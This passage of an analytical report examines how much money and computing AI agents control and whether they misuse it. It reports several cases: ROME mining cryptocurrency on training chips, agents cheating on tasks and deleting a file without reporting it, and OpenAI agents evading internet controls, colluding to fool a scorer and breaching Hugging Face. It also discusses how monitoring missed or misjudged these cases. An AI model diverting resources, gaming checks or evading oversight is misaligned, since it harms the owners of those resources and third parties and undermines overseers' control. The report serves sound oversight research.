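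Most of the increase came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. This is good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but weaker evidence of what the agents then do. A downloaded tool may be used for a single experiment or for months of daily work. The data also leave out chatbots' ready-made connections and companies' in-house tools. In one registry, 1 per cent of the servers accounted for 79 per cent of downloads, so a few popular browser tools could have caused much of the rise.

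Most of this activity also does not involve money. Software and IT tools made up 67 per cent of published tools and about 90 per cent of downloads. Tools for finance, business management and customer service made up 18 per cent of published tools but only about 4 per cent of downloads.

### Payment tools and payments

The blog post reports that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. The implied doubling time is

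12 months ÷ log₂(1,200 ÷ 46) = 12 ÷ 4.7

or about two and a half months. The paper's figures, 47 servers in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, give the same result.

The number of payment servers grew very fast, but seems to have grown roughly in line with the number of agent tools of every kind, which rose from about 4,900 to 177,000 over the same 13 months, also doubling about every two and a half months. The figures therefore don't show a special rush to let agents pay for things.

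It is also unclear how many of these servers can send money. Stein rated payment servers by level. Level 1 servers only show information such as past payments, level 2 servers create payment requests, level 3 servers pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and level 4 servers pay directly, for example in cryptocurrency. The paper describes the 1,578 servers in one place as able to execute payments and in another as having payment tools of any kind, so the total may include some that only display invoices.

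Even an exact count of servers would be a poor measure of the money they move. Suppose one server belongs to a hobbyist and moves $200 a month, while another belongs to a payment company and moves $200 million. If 25 people copy the hobbyist, the number of servers rises from 2 to 27, but the monthly total rises by only $5,000, or 0.0025 per cent.

The count of payment servers can also miss large sums. An agent that controls a browser can pay on almost any website where it has a login. But the study's instructions to the classifying model list a program that controls the mouse and keyboard as an example of a server with no payment function. Since general-purpose tools like this are gaining share, the count may capture less and less of what agents can pay for.

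In May 2026 the AI company Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings (*Automation's Early Footprint*, 2026). Cohere searched seven directories and found many servers that Stein's search was not designed to find, so comparing its count with the 177,436 tools of three months earlier, which would imply a doubling time of six weeks, is not a reliable way to measure growth. Cohere estimated that only 2.6 per cent of the tools carry out a recognised work task from start to finish, and it describes its data as a measure of supply rather than adoption.

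Tool counts are more useful as an early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A central bank that saw many new tools for irreversible cryptocurrency payments could ask banks and payment companies about them before any losses appeared. This is partly why the institute carried out the project with the Bank of England.

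### How closely people supervise agents

Surveys and developers' own data provide more evidence about supervision. In a survey of organisations that deploy agents, cited by Stein, 68 per cent restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. This limit is reassuring for long projects but less so for payments, because an agent can send $10 million in one step. Like the treasury surveys, this one counts respondents rather than dollars.

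Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what agents did. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a user's instruction and its next stop. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had completed 750 sessions.

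This is some of the best direct evidence that users give agents more authority as they come to trust them. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users, so the evidence does not show that they stop paying attention. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That works fairly well for code, which a developer can test and often undo, but less well for a payment that settles in seconds.

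Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its public API, the service that lets other companies build products on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimate of involvement as an upper bound. In one group of actions, agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency for profit with little direction, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The sample also gives every action the same weight, so correcting a spelling mistake counts as much as buying $1 million of shares.

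In another study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the dollar value of a typical task rose by about 25 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. It calculated this by comparing the tasks with freelance job postings, so the figure reflects what the work might have cost to buy. It doesn't measure agents' authority to spend money, since an agent that does $500 of programming may have none.

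None of these figures measures how well people check agents' actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding task, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

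If people who approve payments did no better than the testers, having them review all $10 million in the opening example would reduce the unchecked amount only to $8.64 million. They might well do better, because the testers were working on a project that was not their own, while a finance clerk may lose her job over a bad payment. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same requests. The experiment still shows that a reviewer's approval should not count as a full check until somebody has tested the reviewer.

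Anthropic made the automated check the default on several plans in August 2026. As this kind of change spreads, the share of actions that people approve will fall, even where supervision has improved. A good measure would therefore count human and automated checks separately, especially since an automated check may have the same weaknesses as the agent it supervises.

### What card networks disclose

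Card networks come closest to measuring actual spending. In December 2025 Visa said that AI agents had made "hundreds" of controlled purchases through its work with partners. Ten months later, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that the company had processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year but had not disclosed how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said the agent business remained "very small" relative to the company's size and that few consumers were using it yet.

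Visa does publish other details of how people pay. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that contactless payments made up 75 per cent of face-to-face Visa transactions in the US, and that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months. Visa promotes AI shopping heavily and would probably publish the number of such purchases if it were impressive, so the omission is weak evidence that the number is low.

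Even a small share of Visa's business could be a lot of money. Visa's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports $3.7 trillion in payments for a single quarter, and 0.1 per cent of that would be $3.7 billion.

The closest available figure to a market-wide one is an estimate that Mastercard cited in July 2026 and Hobart-Williams also reports. It puts agents' involvement at 0.4 per cent of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2 per cent by value, which makes the average purchase involving an agent about half the size of the average online purchase. If online sales were $7 trillion a year, agents would be involved in about $14 billion. Shoppers would have delegated at most that much to agents, because an agent may only have found a product that the shopper then chose to buy.

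As agents become more common, the number of transactions may become a worse measure of how much money they spend. The Miami Herald's *Visa CEO touts AI 'agentic commerce' to expand Visa's business* reports that the CEO, McInerney, expects an agent might split one purchase into several to get a better price. Splitting a $300 order between three sellers would triple the number of transactions without increasing the amount spent.

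Surveys of shoppers give much higher figures because they include people who use AI only for research. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that 48 per cent of online shoppers had used some form of AI for research. A shopper who asks a chatbot to compare two vacuum cleaners has delegated no money, though the chatbot may influence her choice.

### Forecasts and who gains from them

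In October 2025, the research company Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028 AI agents would intermediate 90 per cent of purchasing between businesses, and that more than $15 trillion would pass through "AI agent exchanges". A company might count a purchase as intermediated because an agent found the supplier, even if a buyer negotiated the contract and a finance director approved the payment. Gartner's *AI's Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think* discusses how sellers will need to make their products readable by machines, which would matter even if agents only searched.

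Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, missed that distinction when it reported the forecast as a sign that AI was on track to take over most of the world's business purchasing.

If agents now handled the same 0.2 per cent of business purchasing as of online shopping, their share would have to double almost nine times between July 2026 and the end of 2028, about once every three months, to reach 90 per cent. The number of tool servers has grown faster than that, but companies would have to change contracts, approvals and accounting systems as well as install software. If intermediation includes search and comparison, the forecast could come true without companies giving agents much authority to buy.

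Other forecasts are even less direct measures of what AI agents control. In August 2025 Gartner predicted that 40 per cent of business applications would include specialised AI agents by 2026, up from less than 5 per cent. An application would count even if its agent only drafted e-mails or nobody used it. According to Consumer Goods Technology, Gartner also expects 20 per cent of monetary transactions to be programmable by 2030, to give agents "economic agency". That share might include Siemens's rule-based transfers between its own accounts. Gartner's (2026) forecast of $2.52 trillion of AI spending for 2026 covers what people and companies spend on AI, not what AI systems spend.

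Many of those who publish or promote high figures gain from them. Visa earns fees on payments and told investors in April that AI shopping would expand its market. Mastercard distributes a Juniper Research report on the AI shopping market that ranks Mastercard first among payment infrastructure providers. Gartner sells advice to companies, which have more reason to buy it if they expect rapid change. These interests may help explain why so many forecasts rely on broad terms such as "mediated", though they don't make the forecasts wrong. Analysts' estimates of the market in 2030 go as high as $5 trillion, and the lowest are a small fraction of that, which suggests they disagree about what to count as well as how fast the market will grow.

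Too few forecasts have reached their deadlines to score the forecasters meaningfully. The clearest test is Visa's prediction in December 2025 that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. Judging by McInerney's remarks in October, that seems optimistic, though the season is not over. Even if the prediction comes true, it could mean very little, because three million people making two purchases each would add up to six million transactions, about 0.002 per cent of Visa's annual total. A forecast of dollars spent without a person's approval would have been much more informative.

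### A reporting form

A company could report what its agents control on one page, mostly using records it already has. The form below combines the five questions asked about earlier delegations with Stein's payment scale, Stein's proposal to track agents' share of transactions, and a reviewer test like Anthropic's. It is filled in for an imaginary manufacturer whose agent buys spare parts.

| Question | Example entry for October 2026 |
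|---|---|
| Which AI model does the agent use? | Name and version of the model |
| How much did it commit? | $4 million, 8% of the company's purchases |
| What did it decide? | Chose the supplier for $3 million; placed orders that staff had chosen for $1 million |
| What may it buy? | Spare parts from 60 approved suppliers |
| How can it pay? | Level 3, through a payment company |
| What is the most it could commit before someone stopped it? | $250,000, its daily limit |
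| How much did people review before the order? | 40% by value of the purchases for which it chose the supplier |
| How many bad orders did reviewers catch in a test? | 20 of 50 |
| What automated checks apply? | Supplier list and daily limit; not tested |
| How long would it take to withdraw its authority? | 10 minutes to cancel access; three weeks to replace its work |
| Who can see the full record? | Internal audit every month; outside auditor every year |

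The agent decided how to spend $3 million, so the unchecked amount is $3 million × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or $2.52 million. Because the reviewers were tested on only 50 orders, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent, which puts the unchecked amount between about $2.35 million and $2.67 million. The company could also truthfully announce that AI handled $4 million of purchases, or tell a regulator that agents chose suppliers for only $1.8 million without human review.

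An auditor could check the amounts against the company's ledger. The test of reviewers is easier to manipulate, because staff who know false orders are coming will read more carefully for a few days. Anthropic's testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and a company could similarly spread its false orders over several months without announcing them.

The name of the model matters most to a regulator. A regulator with forms from 2,000 such manufacturers could add up the unchecked amounts for each model. If 1,500 of them used the same one, that model would be making about $3.8 billion of unchecked purchasing decisions a month, a total no company could see from its own accounts.

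## What AI agents have done with resources entrusted to them

The imaginary manufacturer's form shows only how much its agent could misuse. Evidence on whether agents actually misuse resources comes from a few experiments, one developer's training logs, and a growing number of tests and user reports.

Suppose an agent has $10,000 to spend on office supplies, and the company loses $500 of it. That could have happened in four ways:

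- Error: the agent ordered the wrong paper.
- Overspending: it ordered the right paper, but far too much.
- Manipulation by outsiders: a stranger sent it a fake invoice, and it paid.
- Diversion: it spent the money on something the company had not authorised, and nobody had put it up to this.

Only diversion bears directly on the argument that a misaligned AI could use the resources people give it, although $500 would be missing in every case. Errors and overspending may even slow delegation by giving companies a reason to lower spending limits. Manipulation is indirectly relevant because the stranger with the fake invoice could be another AI system.

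User reports don't show how common each kind is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents that people described online, sorted by a language model. The most common label is overeagerness, at 43 per cent, and 17 per cent of the reports involve destructive actions. No listed category covers diverted money or chips, though some cases may be among the 1,555 reports labelled "other misalignment". Nobody verified the reports, and users are much more likely to notice a deleted file than a few missing chip-hours.

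### Claude's shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent received a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It chose what to stock, set prices and decided when to reorder. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

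The shop lost money, partly through errors. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes without researching what they cost, and its worst losses came from buying many of them and selling them for less than it paid. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

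An auditor might well have mistaken the invented account for embezzlement, since embezzlers also send customers' money to accounts their employers do not own. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to find out whether the account existed and who could withdraw from it.

Other losses came from manipulation. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would drop discount codes, then began offering them again within days.

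A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and extended the business to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic also gave the agent a manager, a second AI system called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts would have. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of its manager, and noted that the two systems shared the same blind spots because they ran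 on the same model. This is direct but very small-scale evidence for the earlier doubt about having one copy of a model check another.

The shop remained easy to manipulate. Both systems were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Someone persuaded the shopkeeper that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the system. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), the project lost more than $1,000.

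Anthropic describes no case in which the agent used the shop's money for its own purposes. The closest it came was offering an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge against thieves. It had no authority to hire anyone, but the offer was for the shop's benefit. The experiment was a weak test of whether an agent would divert money, however. In the second phase the agent had no way to make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase. The sums were also small, so a misaligned AI that was waiting for a larger budget would have had no reason to reveal itself.

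Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. That fits the premise about widening authority, but Andon Labs studies AI-run businesses, so it has a research reason to expand, which an ordinary retailer lacks.

### Agents that spend too much

Overspending is probably the most familiar misuse among people who run agents. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) mention colleagues who spent their research budgets alarmingly fast and a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. They also cite AI agents that got into an endless discussion with each other. In cases like these, the agents work on the assigned task or something close to it, and nobody has told them what the work is worth.

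Many providers respond with usage limits. A limit caps the loss, but it can also waste what the user has already spent. If a job needs $12 of computing and the limit stops it at $10, the user may have paid $10 for unfinished work.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen that tested whether an AI system can divide a limited budget sensibly. In one version, an agent split the money among other agents working on parts of a project, such as planning, coding and testing. In the other, the agent only estimated how much each extra dollar would improve the quality of each part, and an ordinary algorithm split the money.

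Suppose an agent has $6 to spend in steps of $2. It estimates that the first, second and third steps would add 30, 15 and 5 points of quality if spent on coding, and 20, 10 and 5 points if spent on testing. The algorithm picks the three largest gains, 30, 20 and 15, for a total of 65 points. Spending all $6 on coding would add 50.

The algorithm's splits preserved more of the quality achieved with an unlimited budget. Its advantage grew as the budget shrank from 80 to 50 to 30 per cent of the unlimited amount, and as the projects became harder. In related early experiments, agents could predict what tasks would need but could not always work out the best allocation from those predictions. This suggests that some overspending comes from poor calculation, which companies can fix cheaply by having agents estimate what each task needs and simpler software divide the budget.

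Using the algorithm would not prevent an agent from steering money. If the agent exaggerated the benefit of testing, the algorithm would allocate more money to testing based on that exaggerated estimate.

### How ROME's developers found the mining

The clearest recorded case of an agent diverting resources happened during the training of ROME, an agent built by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. ROME learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempted software tasks inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and training strengthened the behaviour that led to passing tests.

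*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from an AI team's training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and others like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker.

The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The developers then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with ROME's activity records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions that produced it.

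ROME used chips provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to a computer outside the company. Its task prompts did not ask for either action, and the tasks did not require them, so according to its developers' account, ROME diverted the chips from their intended use.

The team's first warning came from network traffic, not from the training curves, the graphs developers use to follow a model's progress. Mining has to communicate with the outside world to earn anything, so a firewall may detect it. The firewall would not have detected an agent that used spare chips to work on a problem of its own and kept the results on the same machine.

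The developers reviewed the logs of the whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set boundaries, and failures of honesty or transparency. They collected and generated examples of each, and built a system that added temptations to otherwise normal tasks, for example by nudging an agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. They then produced model solutions that avoided these temptations and used those solutions in further training.

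### What the ROME account leaves out

The account does not specify how many chips ROME used, how long it mined, how many episodes there were, or whether it earned anything. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the published description is consistent with a cost to the company of $2 (one chip for an hour) or $336,000 (1,000 chips for a week).

The paper also does not identify who would have received the proceeds. Mining software normally pays into a wallet, and the wallet in ROME's commands would have been one of the most informative facts about the case. The developers report no experiment to find the cause of the mining, and they did not report measuring it before and after the new training to show whether the training stopped it.

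They call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase combines two different ideas, since an instrumental action is a step towards a goal and a side effect serves no goal.

### Why ROME might have mined

Reinforcement learning rewards an episode for its result, so it can also strengthen behaviour that contributed nothing to that result. If ROME happened to start a miner in an episode and then passed the tests, training could have reinforced the mining as well. Training would have done little to discourage mining as long as it did not lower the score.

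With access to powerful chips, ROME may have mined cryptocurrency because it was continuing a familiar pattern from its training data, not because it had any use for the money. That data drew on about a million GitHub repositories and on terminal sessions from developer forums, which covered tasks such as system administration. Other AI models produced many of the worked examples. Mining programs are common in public code, and criminals often install them on other people's servers, so the data very likely included both the software and descriptions of its misuse.

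Someone outside may have tricked the agent. The developers ruled out a conventional break-in because the agent had started the actions itself, but an agent also does that when it follows instructions hidden in a file or installs a software package that someone has tampered with. The task prompts were harmless, but the account does not say whether the team checked every file and package the agent opened. If one of them was malicious, the case should be classed as manipulation.

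**Resources as a means.** ROME may have mined because money would help it reach some further goal. This explanation would matter most to the argument about delegation. The outside connection offers some support for it, since an agent would need somewhere to store its gains if it wanted to keep them after an episode ended. But remote connections are also routine in system administration. Each training episode was short and separate, and nothing in the account suggests that ROME remembered earlier episodes or went back to any earnings.

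ROME could have learned from its training data how to mine cryptocurrency, and reinforcement learning could have made it do so more often. On the published evidence, this combination of the two explanations seems most likely, because neither requires goals that last beyond a single task.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Side effect of training | Mining becomes more frequent as reinforcement learning proceeds, especially after episodes in which it coincided with a high score |
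| Copied pattern | The commands or wallet address match text in the training data; a model trained without that text does not mine |
| Outside trick | Instructions to mine appear in a file or package the agent had just opened |
| Resources as a means | The agent controls the wallet, spends from it, or looks for other resources when somebody blocks mining |

The team could test the first explanation by giving the same tasks, say 1,000 of them, to saved versions of ROME from before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose the earlier version never mined and the later one did so ten times. If reinforcement learning made no difference, all ten cases would come from the later version only about once in 1,000 times. But mining may have been much rarer than that. If it happened once in 10,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 tasks would produce no cases about 90 per cent of the time.

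The developers' remedy cannot show why the agent mined, because training on good examples might suppress mining whatever its cause. The remedy is least reassuring if the agent mined as a means to something else, which is the most important case, because the agent could instead learn to avoid mining only where a firewall would detect it.

### Cheating on tasks

Researchers have much more data on cheating than on diversion. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

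| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its tie with Fable 5.2 means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

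Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent misused its authority to delete files, but it did so to complete its assigned job.

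Cheating on a task and diverting resources can occur separately. Suppose a company gives two agents 100 chip-hours each to make a program run faster. One spends two chip-hours altering the timer so that the program only appears faster. It has cheated, and the company has gained nothing, but the agent has not diverted the chips to another use. The other spends 95 chip-hours improving the program and five mining cryptocurrency. It would pass a test that examined only the program.

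Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, defines diversion differently. He counts computing capacity spent on gaming a test, because the owner wanted working software, but not an honest attempt that fails. His definition makes sense for measuring what the owner loses. The difference between gaming a test and taking resources matters more when asking whether an AI system could accumulate resources, because it cannot save up a false test score or pay an accomplice with it. A false score can still help an agent win a larger budget, as the reruns in Epoch AI's test might have done.

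Cheating may also be a sign of worse to come. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating should worry people who use such models where more is at stake. Some evidence supports this: according to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A low cheating rate is good news about a model's habits, but it is weaker evidence that the model won't misbehave more seriously, because a misaligned AI that was biding its time would also have reason to avoid cheating.

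Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated, compared with 34 per cent when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, cheating was still more common among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted (70 per cent) than among those that had seen nothing (32 per cent).

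Vaid's result matters for anyone who gives budgets to many agents that share their work, although Vaid did not study money or chips. If diversion of resources spread in the same way, a company that caught one agent doing this would also have to remove the example from the shared record.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far agents may go to cheat. Pinter cites it as a case of one company's AI agents imposing costs on another company, and OpenAI's account supports that. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

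Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". If that is right, the agents were still pursuing their assigned task, but by means nobody would have allowed.

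Only part of the incident concerns entrusted resources. OpenAI had given the agents computing time and access to a test environment, and they used both in an unauthorised attack to break into Hugging Face systems, which nobody had given them access to. The case therefore combines the older threat model with the newer one.

How fast a company can take resources back depends partly on how soon it recognises what its agents are doing. OpenAI and ROME's developers could both have stopped their agents, but at first they misjudged what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, and the breach of Hugging Face came weeks later, in July. ROME's developers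 had mistaken their first alerts for an ordinary security problem.

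## What audits and fraud records show about trusted people

Few cases of AI agents diverting resources have been recorded, and most are thinly documented. Fraud investigators and economists have examined thousands of cases in which people misused money that an employer or a government had entrusted to them. They have measured how long diversion lasts, who notices it and how much checking reduces it. Some of these findings depend on people's fear of dismissal or prison, so those may not apply to AI agents.

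### Why a sensible principal tolerates some loss

The economics of delegation usually starts from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which calls the total cost of relying on a delegate the agency cost. *Back to Jensen and Meckling*, a University of Delaware lecture note, divides this cost into monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on checking the delegate. Bonding costs are what the delegate spends to reassure the principal, for example by putting down a deposit he would lose if he cheated. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the delegate's choices are not the best ones for the principal.

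Suppose a company gives a purchasing manager $10 million a year and can choose how much to spend on checking his work.

| Spent on checking | Loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $50,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| $150,000 | $80,000 | $230,000 |

The company does best by spending $50,000 on checks and accepting a loss of $150,000, because spending another $100,000 would save only $70,000. A well-managed company can therefore still have some diversion, and one that finds none may be spending too much on checks. The remaining loss also includes losses from steering, as when a manager never steals but always buys from a friend.

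Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk survive partly because some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. Accountants apply the same idea to payments when they segregate duties.

### What fraud investigators report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects details of cases from its members. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for, in 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A few enormous frauds raised the average loss to about $1.46 million.

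Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, internal audits 15 per cent and management reviews 13 per cent. Automated monitoring of transactions exposed only about 3 per cent. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and suppliers.

| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
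| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |
| One person | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two people | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 months |

Senior people took more money each month and kept going for longer. Two or more people colluded in 49 per cent of cases. These groups took money faster than individuals but did not keep going any longer, perhaps because accomplices can get round each other's checks but can also give each other away.

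Median losses also rose with length of service, from $50,000 for people in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years. This fits the premise that principals give people more authority as they come to trust them, though long-serving employees are also more likely to hold senior jobs.

### Frauds that nobody found

These figures probably under-represent small thefts, because ACFE asked each member about the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE accepted a case only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible.

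Undetected frauds do not appear in the data. Suppose ten employees are stealing from a company, and it catches five of them after a year each. Its records would show a typical duration of 12 months, even if the other five stole for a decade. The true median duration of fraud is therefore unknown and could be much longer than a year.

ACFE's members also estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year. They have a lot of experience of fraud, but they mostly see organisations that have suffered it. To match the estimate, a company with $1 billion in revenue would have to lose $50 million a year, or about 480 frauds of the median size or 34 of the average size.

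ACFE applies the 5 per cent to the world's economic output to get a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion. That calculation treats output as revenue, but companies' combined revenue is larger than output because they sell to one another. ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2018) discussed such projections under the more cautious heading "Projecting Total Fraud Losses Based on Imperfect Data".

### The diversion formula with measured figures

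In the earlier hypothetical example of diversion, an AI agent took 0.5 per cent of $10 million a month, or $50,000, for 12 months, for a total of $600,000. The duration matches ACFE's median, but $50,000 a month is high by human standards.

| Inputs | Loss per month | Months | Loss before recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | $50,000 | 12 | $600,000 |
| Typical fraud | $9,400 | 12 | $112,800 |
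| Three or more people | $27,000 | 12 | $324,000 |
| Owner or executive | $20,700 | 23 | $476,100 |

The typical fraud comes to slightly more than the $104,000 median because multiplying medians does not give an exact median. A loss of $600,000 is at the 75th percentile of ACFE's cases, so it is plausible for a large fraud but not a typical one. Leaving out recoveries was reasonable, since 56 per cent of the organisations recovered nothing and only 15 per cent recovered everything.

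The share of money that fraudsters diverted is harder to check because ACFE's figures do not include how much each of them controlled. Taking $9,400 a month would be less than 0.1 per cent of a $10 million monthly budget but nearly 5 per cent of a $200,000 one.

The median fraud, $104,000, would buy a small amount of computing power. At $2 per chip-hour, it would pay for 52,000 chip-hours, enough to run about six chips for a year.

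### School grants in Uganda

Researchers can measure diversion more completely if they follow all the money in a programme instead of waiting for someone to report a theft. In *Local Capture* (2004), Reinikka and Svensson did this for a Ugandan grant meant to pay for textbooks, chalk and other school supplies. The central government sent the money to district offices, which were supposed to pass it on.

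A school with 300 younger and 200 older pupils was due about 1.55 million shillings a year. Researchers surveyed 250 primary schools and compared the schools' own records for 1991 to 1995 with what the government had released. They valued supplies at market prices. On average, schools received 13 per cent of the money, which would be about 200,000 shillings a year for the school in the example, and most schools received nothing.

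District records confirmed that the money had reached the districts, so the losses occurred there. Reinikka and Svensson found no sign that officials had spent the missing money on other public services. Anecdotal evidence suggested that much of it paid for political activities and patronage.

Most schools did not know they were entitled to the grant, so they had no reason to complain. Schools in richer areas received more, probably because they had more resources to find out what they were owed and to protest. Teachers' salaries were less exposed because teachers knew what they should be paid. But a clean-up of the payroll revealed that in 1993 about 20 per cent of salaries went to teachers who did not exist, which left no unpaid teacher to complain.

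Surveys in other African countries also found large losses. In Tanzania 57 per cent of the non-salary money for primary schools went missing, and in Ghana 49 per cent, though the Ghanaian figure relies on people's memories. In Zambia most of the grant money reached schools when a rule fixed the amount, but only about a quarter did when district officials had discretion. The schools also understood the fixed grant well, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the rule and how much from the schools' knowledge of it.

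Recipients who know what they are owed would also protect some of the money that AI agents handle. A supplier who has invoiced €400,000 will notice if the money does not arrive. Nobody is waiting for a company's idle chips, so their diversion could go unnoticed, like a salary paid to a teacher who does not exist.

### Audited roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits reduce theft in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road, typically with about $8,800 of public money. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, before building began, that auditors would definitely come.

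Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug samples from each finished road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. Other staff checked local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. The team also built test roads where they knew there was no theft, so that they could allow for materials lost during construction.

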